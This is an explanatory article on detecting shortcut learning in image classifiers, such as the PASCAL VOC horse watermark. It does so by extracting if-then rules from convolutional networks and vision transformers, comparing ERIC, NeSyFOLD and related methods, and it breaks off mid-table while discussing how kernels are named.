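# Checking a Vision Model for Shortcuts with Extracted Rules

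## What is a shortcut, and why can test accuracy miss it?

An image classifier is a program that learns to sort pictures into classes from examples that people have labelled. It can get the labels right by using something other than the object, such as the background or a mark that appears on many pictures of one class. Researchers call this shortcut learning. One way to look for it in a neural network is to translate the network's decisions into if-then rules, read the rules, and test the ones that look wrong.

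The horse pictures in PASCAL VOC are the standard example. PASCAL VOC is a public collection of photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object, which researchers used for years to compare classifiers. The 2007 edition holds 9,963 pictures. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a small copyright tag at the bottom, typically in the lower left corner. Samek and Müller (2019) explain in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the pictures came from an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a watermark. Neither the organisers of the PASCAL VOC challenge nor its participants noticed the tags for many years.

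Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, came across the tag while comparing a deep neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises thousands of small texture measurements from a picture and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. They scored both models by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the pictures that contain an object above the ones that don't. The mean over all 20 classes was 72.12% for the network and 59.99% for the Fisher vector model. On horses, the two were almost level, at 81.60% and 80.45%. Going by the scores, both had learned to recognise horses about equally well.

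In hindsight, there was a hint in the same results. The Fisher vector model scored only 49.58% on sheep and 47.60% on cows, and it's a bit odd for a model to do that much better on one large grazing animal than on two others. But many harmless causes could explain such a gap, so it wouldn't prompt an investigation by itself.

Heatmaps revealed the tag. A heatmap is an image overlay that marks the pixels to which some method attributes a model's decision. The method used here splits the model's output score among the pixels so that the shares add up to the score. The network's shares fell on the horse, while almost all of the Fisher vector model's score fell in the bottom left corner, where a close look showed the tag. Averaging that model's heatmaps over many horse pictures highlighted the same corner.

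Editing the pictures gave better evidence. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) erased the tag from a horse picture, and the Fisher vector model no longer classified it as a horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse. These tests used example pictures, so they don't show how many tagged horse pictures the model would stop classifying as horses without the tag.

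The tag can't be the model's only cue for horses, since four fifths of the horse pictures don't have one. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar heatmaps and found that the model also used hurdles and other show-ring scenery, and sometimes the horse and rider. A classifier can use several cues for the same class, only some of which are shortcuts.

Neural networks can take shortcuts too. The comparison can't separate the effect of the network's design from the effect of its data, because the network was first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection that includes zebras and sorrel horses, and its VOC training pictures came from the 2012 edition rather than the 2007 one. The same network also had a shortcut of its own. The researchers had padded pictures at the borders to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly changed the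 network's output for "aeroplane". In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network to flag the VOC horses as anomalies among ImageNet pictures. Its heatmaps highlighted the same watermark, though they did not try removing it.

### Shortcuts, artefacts and intended features

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that the classifier was not meant to use. The *intended feature* is the property of the image that should decide the label for the task. For horses, this is roughly the shape and look of the animal. A *dataset artefact* is a mark or pattern left by how the images were collected. The copyright tag is an artefact that served as a shortcut.

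Some shortcuts reflect real patterns in the world rather than artefacts of data collection. The Fisher vector model recognised boats largely by the water at the bottom of the picture. Given a shipwreck on land, it found strong evidence against "boat" and answered "aeroplane". Boats are on water most of the time, so the VOC photographers didn't introduce this correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls such correlations world-induced, and calls those that come from how people gathered the data sampling-induced. More careful collection would get rid of the tag, but a representative sample of boat pictures would still mostly show boats on water.

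The intended feature depends on what the classifier is for. A person has to specify that purpose before anyone can call a feature a shortcut, because the pictures alone don't determine it. *Navigating Shortcuts* illustrates this with a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. The background is a shortcut if the goal is to tell the birds apart by their own characteristics, but the bird is the distraction and the background is the intended feature if the goal is to sort the pictures by habitat.

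Papers define "shortcut" differently. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), it is a decision rule that does well on familiar data and fails on data of a different kind. In *Navigating Shortcuts*, it is the model's use of the feature. Keeping the word for the feature itself lets us ask separately whether a given model relies on that feature.

A shortcut is also commonly called a "Clever Hans", after a horse in Germany who, around 1900, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to cues that people gave unknowingly, such as head jerks and body orientation. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he couldn't. Erasing the tag is the same kind of test, since it removes the suspected cue to see whether the performance survives. Critics have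 objected that Pfungst never managed the reverse test, which is to give the cue on purpose at the wrong moment and get a wrong answer, as pasting the tag onto the sports car does.

### Why the test score doesn't show it

The usual way to test a classifier is to split one collection of pictures at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training pictures. It can't catch a shortcut, because whatever accident links the feature to the label in the training part links them in the test part too. (The copyright tag was in both parts of VOC.)

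Take an invented test set of 1,000 pictures, half with horses, in which tag and horse agree in 980:

| | Horse | No horse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| No tag | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Now suppose a model answers "horse" whenever there is a tag and "no horse" otherwise, ignoring everything else in the picture. It is right on 490 + 490 pictures, so it scores 98%. Write $p$ for the share of horse pictures with a tag and $q$ for the share of other pictures with a tag. With equal classes, the accuracy of this tag-only model is

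$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q).$$

Here $p = 0.98$ and $q = 0.02$, so the accuracy is 98%. If tag and horse are independent in a second test, then $p = q$ and the same model's accuracy is exactly 50%, however common the tag is.

A second model that goes by the shape of the animal and makes occasional mistakes could also score 98%, so the score alone can't distinguish the two models. They differ on the 20 pictures where tag and horse disagree, all of which the tag-only model gets wrong. These pictures are only 2% of the test set, and someone can pick them out only if they already thought to record which pictures have tags. If tag and horse always agreed, there would be no such pictures, and no test set drawn the same way could separate the two models.

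The numbers are deliberately extreme. In VOC, only a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. If no other pictures had carried one, a tag-only model would have scored 60% on a balanced set ($p = 0.2$, $q = 0$). Real shortcuts are hard to spot partly because models usually use them alongside other features, so they account for only part of the score.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the same thing with a small experiment on a real network. They trained it to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. The network scored very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when location no longer indicated the answer. They also describe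 a more serious case, in which a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

Ordinary training does nothing to discourage this. It adjusts the model to make fewer errors on labeled pictures, but the labels don't indicate *why* a picture counts as a horse. If the tag is easier to pick up than the animal, the model can learn to use the tag instead.

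### What is inside a convolutional network

Researchers usually extract rules of this kind from convolutional networks. The basic part of these networks is the kernel (also called a filter), a small grid of learned numbers. The network slides each kernel across the image and computes how strongly the patch at each position matches the kernel's pattern. The result is the kernel's activation at that position. Kernels in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges. Kernels in later layers take the earlier activations as input, so they cover larger areas of the image and can respond to more complicated patterns, such as a leg or a line of text.

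The last convolutional layer commonly has a few hundred kernels. In many designs the network averages each kernel's activations over the whole picture, which leaves one number $a_k$ per kernel, and a final linear layer turns these numbers into a score for each class $c$:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\, a_k$$

The network also learns the weights $w_{ck}$ and the constant $b_c$, and its answer is the class with the highest score. (Some networks put further layers in between.) This is a convenient place to look for rules because the decision depends on the image only through a few hundred numbers.

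### Correlated, encoded, relied on

When people say that a classifier "has learned the watermark", they can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the tag and the label are correlated in the data. Anyone can show this without a model by counting the pictures, as in the table above.

A stronger claim is that the network *encodes* the tag, meaning that its internal values contain information about whether a tag is present. For example, kernel 12 in the last layer might be active on pictures with tags and quiet on the rest. But the network may not use this information to choose its answer. If kernel 12 has the same weight for every class, a tag raises all the scores equally and the answer doesn't change. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in a network learning to play the Atari game Breakout. As they read the heatmaps,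 its kernels responded to the ball and paddle before the upper layers could make much use of those responses. This evidence is indirect, because a heatmap shows what contributed to the output and is poorly suited to finding information that doesn't affect it.

The claim that matters for a shortcut is that the model *relies* on a feature, meaning its output would change if the feature were changed and the rest of the image kept the same. If $x'$ is a copy of a picture $x$ that differs only in the tag, the model $f$ relies on the tag for that picture if $f(x') \neq f(x)$. Showing this requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the image or to the network's internal values. Reliance also varies in degree, since the change may flip the class or only lower the score, and may do so on every tagged picture or on a few.

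If a network relies on the tag, it must encode the tag in some form, because the tag can't affect the output without affecting the numbers in between. But encoding the tag doesn't imply relying on it, and neither does a correlation in the data. The correlation was present in the VOC network's test pictures, yet erasing the tag left the network's decision virtually unchanged. That edit doesn't show whether any of the network's kernels responded to the tag.

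### What an extracted rule looks like

Suppose someone has translated a horse classifier into rules over the kernels of its last convolutional layer, counting a kernel as "active" when its activation exceeds some threshold. The result might read:

- if kernel 12 is active, then horse;
- if kernel 31 is active and kernel 7 is not, then horse;
- otherwise, no horse.

On its own this is opaque. But suppose the pictures that most activate kernel 12 all have a copyright tag in the corner, and the active patch is the tag. Then the top rule amounts to "if there is a tag, then horse", with no condition about the animal itself. Rules are useful as a check because they cover the whole class at once, where a heatmap covers one picture, and because anyone reading the list can see a bad condition, even if they had never thought of looking for tags. The rule also suggests an experiment to confirm it, which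 is to erase the tag and run the network again. Until someone does that, the rule is only a suspicion, because the rule set may disagree with the network on some pictures (its fidelity may be low), and kernel 12 may respond to any small white lettering, with the tag just the most common example in this collection.

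## How are rules extracted from a vision model?

The rules about kernel 12 are made up. Extracting real rules means deciding what their conditions refer to, then finding rules that use those conditions and give the same answers as the network.

### Black boxes and internal parts

In a 1995 survey, Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle sorted methods for extracting rules from neural networks by how much of the network they use. Papers on vision still use their terms. A *pedagogical* method treats the network as a black box. It feeds in examples, records the answers, and looks for rules that connect the two. A *decompositional* method finds rules for the network's internal parts and uses them together to account for the output. An *eclectic* method combines the two approaches.

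The black-box approach works well when the inputs already mean something to people. A rule about loan applications, for example, can mention income and age. An image classifier's inputs are pixel values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528 of them, and a reader can't interpret a condition such as "pixel value number 31,204 is above 0.6". The condition also stops holding when a horse in the picture moves a little to the left, so rules over pixels need separate cases for every position and size in which the horse might appear.

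Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (2025), tried to reduce this problem. They cut each picture into small overlapping patches, trained a network to estimate how likely each patch was to belong to each class, and let the rules use those estimates as well as the pixels. They still got large rule sets for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. For CIFAR-10, they attribute this mainly to the many orientations, scales and positions in which an object can appear.

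Kernels make better symbols because a kernel responds to its pattern wherever the pattern occurs in the picture, and in late layers that pattern is often an object or a part of one. Most of the systems below therefore use kernels as the symbols in their rules.

### ERIC

ERIC (Extracting Relations Inferred from Convolutions) is an early system of this kind. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) applied it to an ordinary convolutional network after training, without changing the network. ERIC turns each kernel's response into a true-or-false statement and then fits a decision tree to those statements.

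On image $i$, kernel $k$ produces a grid of activations $A_{i,k}$, with one number per position $(u,v)$. ERIC reduces the grid to a single number, its L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values:

$$\|A_{i,k}\|_1 = \sum_{u,v} |A_{i,k}(u,v)|$$

It then computes a threshold for each kernel, which is the mean of that kernel's norms over the $n$ training images:

$$\theta_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|A_{i,k}\|_1$$

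The literal "kernel $k$ is active" is true for image $i$ if $\|A_{i,k}\|_1 > \theta_k$ and false otherwise. Townsend and colleagues used VGG16, whose last convolutional layer has 512 kernels, so each image becomes a row of 512 true-or-false values.

The norm discards the pattern's position. A kernel that responds to a copyright tag gives about the same norm whether the tag is in the corner or in the middle, so a rule over these literals can't directly express "in the lower left corner". VGG16's standard design passes the whole grid to its final layers, so the network can still use the position.

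The next step is to train a decision tree, which sorts pictures by asking one yes-or-no question at a time. Each question is whether a particular kernel is active. At each step, the algorithm picks the kernel that best separates the classes. It stops at a set depth, or when a branch would hold too small a share of its parent's pictures (under 1% in the main experiments). The end of each branch is assigned the most common class among the training pictures there. The tree learns from the network's answers rather than the correct labels, so if the network mistakes a cow for a horse, the tree should put that cow with the horses.

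Each path from the top of the tree to the end of a branch is then a rule. A path that goes through "kernel 31 active" and "kernel 7 not active" and ends at "horse" becomes "if kernel 31 is active and kernel 7 is not, then horse". ERIC also merges rules where it can. If a class follows from $A$ and $B$, and also from $A$ and not $B$, the merged rule has only $A$ as its condition.

Townsend and colleagues call ERIC mostly decompositional but partly pedagogical, which seems right. It examines the inside of the network up to the chosen layer and treats the later layers as a black box. The tree-fitting algorithm uses only which kernels were active and the network's output, not the weights of the final layers. A kernel can therefore appear in a rule because its activity tends to accompany an output, even if it didn't cause that output.

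### Six images by hand

Suppose a kernel has norms of 9, 8, 7, 2, 1 and 3 on six images, and the network classifies images 1, 2, 3 and 6 as "horse". The threshold is the mean norm, which is 5.

| Image | Norm | Kernel active? | Network's answer | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | yes | horse | horse |
| 2 | 8 | yes | horse | horse |
| 3 | 7 | yes | horse | horse |
| 4 | 2 | no | no horse | no horse |
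| 5 | 1 | no | no horse | no horse |
| 6 | 3 | no | horse | no horse |

ERIC chooses its questions with the Gini index, $1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, which measures how mixed a group is, where $p_c$ is the share of the group in class $c$. Before the split, the network's answers are four "horse" and two "no horse", so the index is $1 - (4/6)^2 - (2/6)^2 \approx 0.44$. The three images with the kernel active are all "horse", so their index is 0. The other three are one "horse" and two "no horse", so theirs is about 0.44 again. The average over the two equal groups is 0.22, so the question halves the index. The most common answer in the inactive group is "no horse", so the rule is "if the kernel is active, then horse; otherwise, no horse".

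The rule agrees with the network on five of the six images. This share is its *fidelity*. For a network $f$, a rule set $R$ and $n$ images,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of images with } R(x_i) = f(x_i)}{n} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 83\%.$$

*Accuracy* is the share of images for which $R(x_i) = y_i$, where $y_i$ is the correct label. It can be higher or lower than fidelity. If only images 1, 2 and 3 show horses, the network is wrong about image 6 and the rule is right about all six, so the rule's accuracy is 100% while its fidelity is 83%. For someone checking the network, image 6 is still a failure of the rule, because the rule hides the network's mistake.

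The rule disagrees with the network on image 6 because of where the threshold is set. With a threshold of 2.5 instead of 5, the kernel would count as active on images 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the rule would match the network on every image. ERIC sets the threshold from the kernel's average response, without checking where the network's answer changes. Turning a number into a yes or no always loses information, and a badly placed threshold loses more than necessary.

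Papers also differ in how they measure fidelity. Boutay and colleagues count a picture that no rule covers as agreement, because their rule set then defaults to the model's own answer. Their fidelity figure can be high even when the rules cover few pictures, so it isn't comparable with ERIC's.

### How much accuracy ERIC lost

Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on road scenes from Places, a large collection of labelled scene photographs. They took five classes (desert road, driveway, forest road, highway and street), trained a separate VGG16 on each of the ten possible sets of three, and extracted rules from each network. With the best settings, the last convolutional layer and a tree of depth five, the rules were on average about 10 percentage points less accurate than the network on validation pictures.

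The drop in accuracy varied widely around the average. For driveway, forest road and street, accuracy fell from 89.7% with the network to 68.9% with the rules. For desert road, forest road and highway, it barely changed, from 80.8% to 80.7%. Even such similar accuracy doesn't show that the rules imitate the network, because the two could be making different mistakes. If they never got the same picture wrong, they would disagree on nearly 40% of the pictures.

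The most accurate rule set was for desert road, forest road and street, with an accuracy of 89.4% compared with the network's 94.8%. It had 25 rules containing 127 literals in total, and used only 33 of the 512 kernels. One rule assigned "street" when kernel LW was active and kernel SG was not. Townsend and colleagues labelled these kernels "crowd" and "grass" after looking at the pictures that most activated them. People without grass is a workable test for a street among these three classes, though not a definition of one. Both the rule and the network misclassified a forest picture with people and no grass as a street, and copying an error like this raises the rules' fidelity to the network but lowers their accuracy.

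ERIC can also extract rules from more than one layer, explaining the kernels of one layer in terms of those in the layer before. With more layers, accuracy dropped and the size of the program grew exponentially. The later systems described here mostly use only the last layer.

### NeSyFOLD and rules with exceptions

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, kept the outline of ERIC but changed the threshold and the way of learning rules. They measure a kernel's response by its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. The threshold is a weighted sum of the mean $\mu_k$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of these norms over the training images:

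$$\theta_k = 0.6\,\mu_k + 0.7\,\sigma_k$$

If the six norms above were L2 norms, their standard deviation would be about 3.11 and the threshold 5.18, so the same three images would count as active. The result is a table of zeros and ones with a row for each image and a column for each kernel.

NeSyFOLD uses a learner called FOLD-SE-M instead of a decision tree. It produces *default rules*, which hold in general but allow exceptions. For example, something flies if it is a bird and not a penguin. The learner adds conditions until a rule covers many pictures from the target class and few from other classes. If the rule still covers too many pictures from other classes, the learner swaps the roles of the two groups and looks for a rule that picks out those pictures. This becomes an exception, which can have exceptions of its own. One setting limits how many pictures from other classes a rule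 may cover for each picture from the target class, and another sets the minimum number of pictures a rule must cover.

A 2023 workshop paper by Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, also titled *NeSyFOLD*, contains a complete program for three kinds of road. Its first line in the original notation is `target(X,'forest_road') :- trees2(X), not house4(X), not ab1(X).` Here `:-` means "if", the commas mean "and", and `ab1` is an exception, short for "abnormal". Written out as if-then rules, the program is:

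```
1. if trees2 and not house4 and not ab1      -> forest road
2. if house5_building2                       -> driveway
3. if not trees1 and not ab2                 -> desert road
4. if trees3 and not house2 and not trees2   -> forest road
5. if not house5_building2 and not road2     -> driveway
6. if not road2                              -> forest road

ab1 holds if house3_building1 and not trees3
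ab2 holds if house1 and not ground1_road1
```

Each name stands for a kernel. An algorithm has labelled each kernel by the objects it responds to, and the number distinguishes kernels with the same label. If `trees2` and `trees3` are active on a picture and `house4` is not, exception `ab1` doesn't hold, because it needs `trees3` to be inactive, so rule 1 gives "forest road". The program classifies 83% of the test pictures correctly.

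The order of the rules matters because the first one that applies decides the class. Rule 3 applies only to pictures left over from rules 1 and 2, although on its own it seems to assign "desert road" to almost anything without trees. Padalkar and colleagues read rule 6 as a catch for unusual forest roads, but it can never apply if the rules are followed strictly from the top. A picture gets past rule 2 only if `house5_building2` is inactive, and rule 5 then takes every remaining picture without `road2`. A reader can't work this out from rule 6 alone, and someone looking for shortcuts could waste time investigating it.

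NeSyFOLD also uses the rules for a different purpose, as part of a new classifier. It keeps the convolutional layers to process the picture and replaces all the layers after them with the rules. Padalkar and colleagues propose using this classifier instead of the original network. Low fidelity to the original network matters a lot to someone who is checking that network, but hardly matters to someone who deploys the new classifier, since the rules make the decisions.

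### NeSyFOLD against ERIC

Padalkar and colleagues compared the two systems on subsets of Places and on a German collection of traffic signs. Size is the total number of conditions in all the rules. The network column gives the accuracy of the network that NeSyFOLD started from.

| Classes | Network accuracy | Fidelity, ERIC / NeSyFOLD | Accuracy, ERIC / NeSyFOLD | Size, ERIC / NeSyFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
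| 2 rooms | 97% | 89% / 93% | 89% / 92% | 52 / 28 |
| 3 rooms | 94% | 82% / 85% | 81% / 84% | 118 / 49 |
| 5 rooms | 85% | 65% / 67% | 63% / 64% | 171 / 131 |
| 10 rooms | 70% | 39% / 46% | 36% / 42% | 208 / 131 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96% | not reported / 94% | 90% / 92% | 127 / 26 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89% | not reported / 83% | 75% / 79% | 176 / 60 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73% / 75% | 73% / 75% | 626 / 418 |

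NeSyFOLD does at least slightly better everywhere, but the averages in the paper overstate the gain in fidelity. The averages are 70% for ERIC over five datasets and 78% for NeSyFOLD over those five plus two road datasets on which it did well. On the five shared datasets, NeSyFOLD averages about 73%, so its lead is about 3 points rather than 8.

The accuracy figures are also hard to compare. ERIC's code is proprietary, so its numbers come from earlier papers, and the two methods used different networks. For the two road sets, ERIC started from networks trained from scratch, while NeSyFOLD started from one already trained on ImageNet. On the test pictures of desert road, driveway and highway, accuracy fell 8.6 points for ERIC, from 83.6% for the network to 75.0% for the rules, and about 10 points for NeSyFOLD, from 89% to 79%. NeSyFOLD's rules were more accurate there, but that may be because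 its network was better.

The reduction in size is more convincing, though the counting method favours NeSyFOLD. A path through a tree lists every condition on it, while a rule in an ordered list can leave out conditions that earlier rules have dealt with. On desert road, forest road and street, ERIC's rules have about five conditions each and NeSyFOLD's about two, but a reader has to keep the earlier rules in mind to interpret one of NeSyFOLD's correctly.

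Both systems got much worse as classes were added. With ten kinds of room, NeSyFOLD's rules agreed with the network on fewer than half the pictures, so reading the rules would tell you little about how that network decides.

### Training kernels to be on or off

Later work mostly focused on the rounding step. A kernel in an ordinary network learns to pass a graded number to the final layers, and its training doesn't encourage it to be clearly on or off. Elite BackProp, a 2021 training method from the three researchers who built ERIC, rewards the network for having only a few strongly active kernels per class. When Padalkar and colleagues retrained their networks with it, the average size of the rule sets fell from 120 to 36, while fidelity rose from 78% to 80% and accuracy from 75% to 78%. The rules were still about 12 points less accurate than the original networks, which averaged about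 90%.

Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, therefore moved the rounding into training. They assign a few kernels to each class, five for the small datasets and twenty for the largest. For every image $n$ and kernel $j$, they squash the norm minus its threshold into a number between 0 and 1:

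$$z_{n,j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\|A_{n,j}\|_2 - \theta_j)}}$$

The target $t_{n,j}$ is 1 if kernel $j$ is assigned to the class of image $n$, and 0 if it isn't. With $N$ images and $F$ kernels, an extra term in the training objective penalises the distance between the two:

$$L_{\text{sparse}} = -\frac{1}{NF}\sum_{n,j}\Big[t_{n,j}\log z_{n,j} + (1-t_{n,j})\log(1-z_{n,j})\Big]$$

After training, most values should be close to 0 or 1 already, so rounding them changes little. They tried five ways of doing this. The averages over seven datasets for two of them, next to NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp, were:

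| Training | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Rule-set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | 90% | 78% | 80% | 36 |
| Usual objective plus new term | 90% | 87% | 87% | 17 |
| New term alone | 26% | 79% | 24% | 14 |

Adding the new term to the usual objective cut the gap between network and rules from 12 points to 3 and halved the length of the rule sets. For this version, the researchers assigned kernels to classes at random before training. That worked slightly better than choosing the kernels that already responded most to each class, which gave 86%. The link between a kernel and a class is therefore imposed by training rather than discovered in the network.

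The network in the last row was trained without the usual objective, so its final layers never learned to classify and its answers were no better than guesses. The extracted rules were still right 79% of the time. The rule learner could hardly have achieved this using the network's answers, so it must have used the correct labels from the dataset. NeSyFOLD probably does too, since this work reuses its pipeline. ERIC, by contrast, fits its tree to the network's answers.

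Rules fitted to the correct labels can contain a shortcut that the network doesn't use. In the earlier example, kernel 12 responds to the copyright tag but never changes the network's answer. A learner that uses the correct labels can still produce "if kernel 12 is active, then horse", because the tag predicts the label in the data. Fitting rules to the network's answers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since a network that recognises horses by their shape also answers "horse" for most pictures with a tag.

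Training with the new term also produces a different network. The rules may describe that network well, but they don't describe an existing network trained without the term, which may use other features.

Other researchers either avoid switching each kernel on or off separately or build networks whose units are binary from the start. *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees* (Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2025) combines convolutional layers with an oblique tree, in which each question compares a weighted sum of a small number of features with a threshold. This preserves graded values, but "0.8 times kernel 12 minus 0.3 times kernel 40 is above 2" is harder to read than "kernel 12 is active".

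### Vision transformers

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which have no kernels of this kind to supply the symbols. A typical one divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 196 square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates each patch's list using information from all the other patches, giving more weight to those it scores as relevant. An extra list, the class token, collects information from the whole picture, and the final layer classifies the picture from that list alone.

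The class token has 768 numbers in the standard base model, and a single number needn't stand for anything in particular. Thresholding each one, as ERIC does with kernels, would be easy but could therefore produce rules that are hard to interpret. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe the general problem, called superposition, in their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. A network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Kernels in convolutional networks can have this problem too, but transformers also lack a kernel's fixed local pattern, because attention mixes the patches differently for every picture.

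Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, avoided this problem by training the model to produce outputs that can serve as symbols. They replaced the final layer with a layer of 128 neurons whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and trained the model with three objectives. The first makes the outputs similar for pictures of the same class and different for pictures of different classes. The second pushes each output $z$ towards 0 or 1 by penalising its entropy, $-z\log z - (1-z)\log(1-z)$, which is highest at $z = 0.5$. The third keeps most outputs near 0. After training, they rounded the outputs and passed them to FOLD-SE-M, as in NeSyFOLD.

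Over the same seven datasets, the rules averaged 98% accuracy, against about 93% for a standard vision transformer. The rule sets averaged about 12 conditions. With ten kinds of room, the rules reached 94% and the standard model 76%. The standard model was trained without the new training objectives, so part of the gain may come from them rather than from the rules.

For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, three rules were enough for 99% accuracy:

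```
1. if bed                                                -> bedroom
2. if not water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1       -> bathroom
3. if refrigerator2                                      -> kitchen
```

Rule 2 makes sense only because rule 1 has already picked out the bedrooms. Among the remaining rooms, one without kitchen equipment must be a bathroom. But the labels make some neurons seem more specific than they are. Padalkar and Gupta found that the neuron in rule 1 consistently responded to beds, while the other two responded to a mixture of things.

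A more basic problem for anyone looking for shortcuts is that the rules can leave out how the model recognised a class. The number of neurons in the rules is almost the same as the number of classes: two for two classes, three for three, five for five, about 12 for ten and about 44 for 43. Training encourages each neuron to respond mainly to one class, so a rule can be accurate and short but come close to "if the bedroom neuron is active, then bedroom". If a horse classifier of this kind used both the animal's shape and a copyright tag, both could feed into one horse neuron, and the rule would look the same as for a model that ignored the tag.

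Padalkar and Gupta report accuracy and size, but not fidelity. They had removed the original final layer, so the new model had no answers apart from the rules' own to compare them with, and they used the standard transformer only as a baseline. Their results show that an accurate classifier can end in rules, but not that rules can describe an existing vision transformer. VisionLogic, another system from 2025, comes closer to doing that. It turns neurons in a vision model's final fully connected layer into predicates and uses causal tests to link them to visual concepts.

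### Short rules against faithful rules

For a fixed network, shorter rules usually mean lower fidelity. When Townsend and colleagues allowed deeper trees in the ERIC experiments, fidelity, accuracy and program size all rose. In the example with six images, if another kernel were active only on image 6, adding "if that kernel is active, then horse" would raise fidelity from 5/6 to 6/6, but there would be one more rule to read.

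The size of a rule set matters because people have to read it. Padalkar and colleagues use size to measure interpretability, citing experiments in which people found larger rule sets harder to interpret. The measure is rough, since the three rules for rooms are very short but still depend on misleading labels.

Shortening a rule set by requiring each rule to cover a minimum number of pictures also removes rules for rare conditions first. A shortcut that affects a fifth of the horse pictures would probably survive, but a hospital marker on a few dozen scans might not, even if the network relies on it whenever it appears. Longer rule sets are therefore more useful to someone who suspects a rare shortcut than to someone who only wants an overview.

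The 2025 work on sparse filters produced shorter and more faithful rules, but it did so by training a new network. Someone checking a classifier already in use can't do this without changing the model they want to check. They can choose better thresholds or accept a longer list of rules.

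## How does a symbol in a rule get its meaning?

Nobody can spot a shortcut in a rule such as "if kernel 12 is active and kernel 40 is not, then horse" until someone has named the kernels. The names don't affect how the rules classify pictures, so replacing every name with a different one would leave the rule set's fidelity unchanged. High fidelity is therefore no evidence that the names are right, and they need separate checks.

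### Naming kernels by eye

The simplest method is to look at the pictures that activate a kernel most. For ERIC, Townsend and colleagues took the ten training pictures with the largest norms for each kernel and looked for what those pictures had in common. Extracting the rules first made this manageable because only the kernels in the rules needed names.

Some kernels were easy to name. Kernels 101, 184 and 334 all responded most to street scenes, but the top pictures for kernel 101 showed mostly walls, those for kernel 184 cars, and those for kernel 334 crowds. Kernel 88 was harder, and they named it "grey" because some of its pictures had large grey areas. For kernel 269, the only pattern they found was that something tended to be in the middle of the picture, with cars in two cases, a lake in another and planks of wood in another. They gave this kernel the placeholder name "TreesMisc"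 and suggested that the network might have learned a pattern that people don't have a word for.

A name chosen this way describes only the kernel's strongest responses. But in ERIC's rules, a kernel counts as active whenever its norm is above average, which can be true of a large share of the training pictures. If a kernel is active on 4,000 pictures, its name is based on ten of them, and the other 3,990 may show the same thing less clearly or show something else.

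### Matching kernels to objects

Padalkar and colleagues automated the naming in NeSyFOLD. They used ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs in which people have marked the object that each pixel belongs to. These markings are called segmentation masks. For each kernel in the rules, the algorithm takes the ten pictures with the largest norms and enlarges the kernel's grid of activations to the size of the picture, which gives the region where the kernel is active. It then gives every object $c$ in the picture a score:

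$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\text{active pixels that belong to } c}{\text{all active pixels}}$$

The algorithm adds up each object's scores over the ten pictures and rescales the totals to sum to 1. It then names the kernel after the highest-scoring object and any others whose scores are within a set margin of it. If the scores are 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, a margin of 0.1 gives the name `cabinets1_door1`.

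The paper calls this score intersection over union (IoU), but the usual definition is different. For two regions $A$ and $B$, it is

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the area that the regions share divided by the area that they cover together. It is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't touch. The difference matters when objects vary in size. Suppose a picture has 100 squares and a kernel is active on ten of them, four on a lamp and six on the wall behind it. The lamp covers five squares in total and the wall covers 60.

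| | Lamp | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Squares covered by the object | 5 | 60 |
| Active squares on the object | 4 | 6 |
| Squares covered by object or active region | 11 | 64 |
| IoU | 4/11 ≈ 0.36 | 6/64 ≈ 0.09 |
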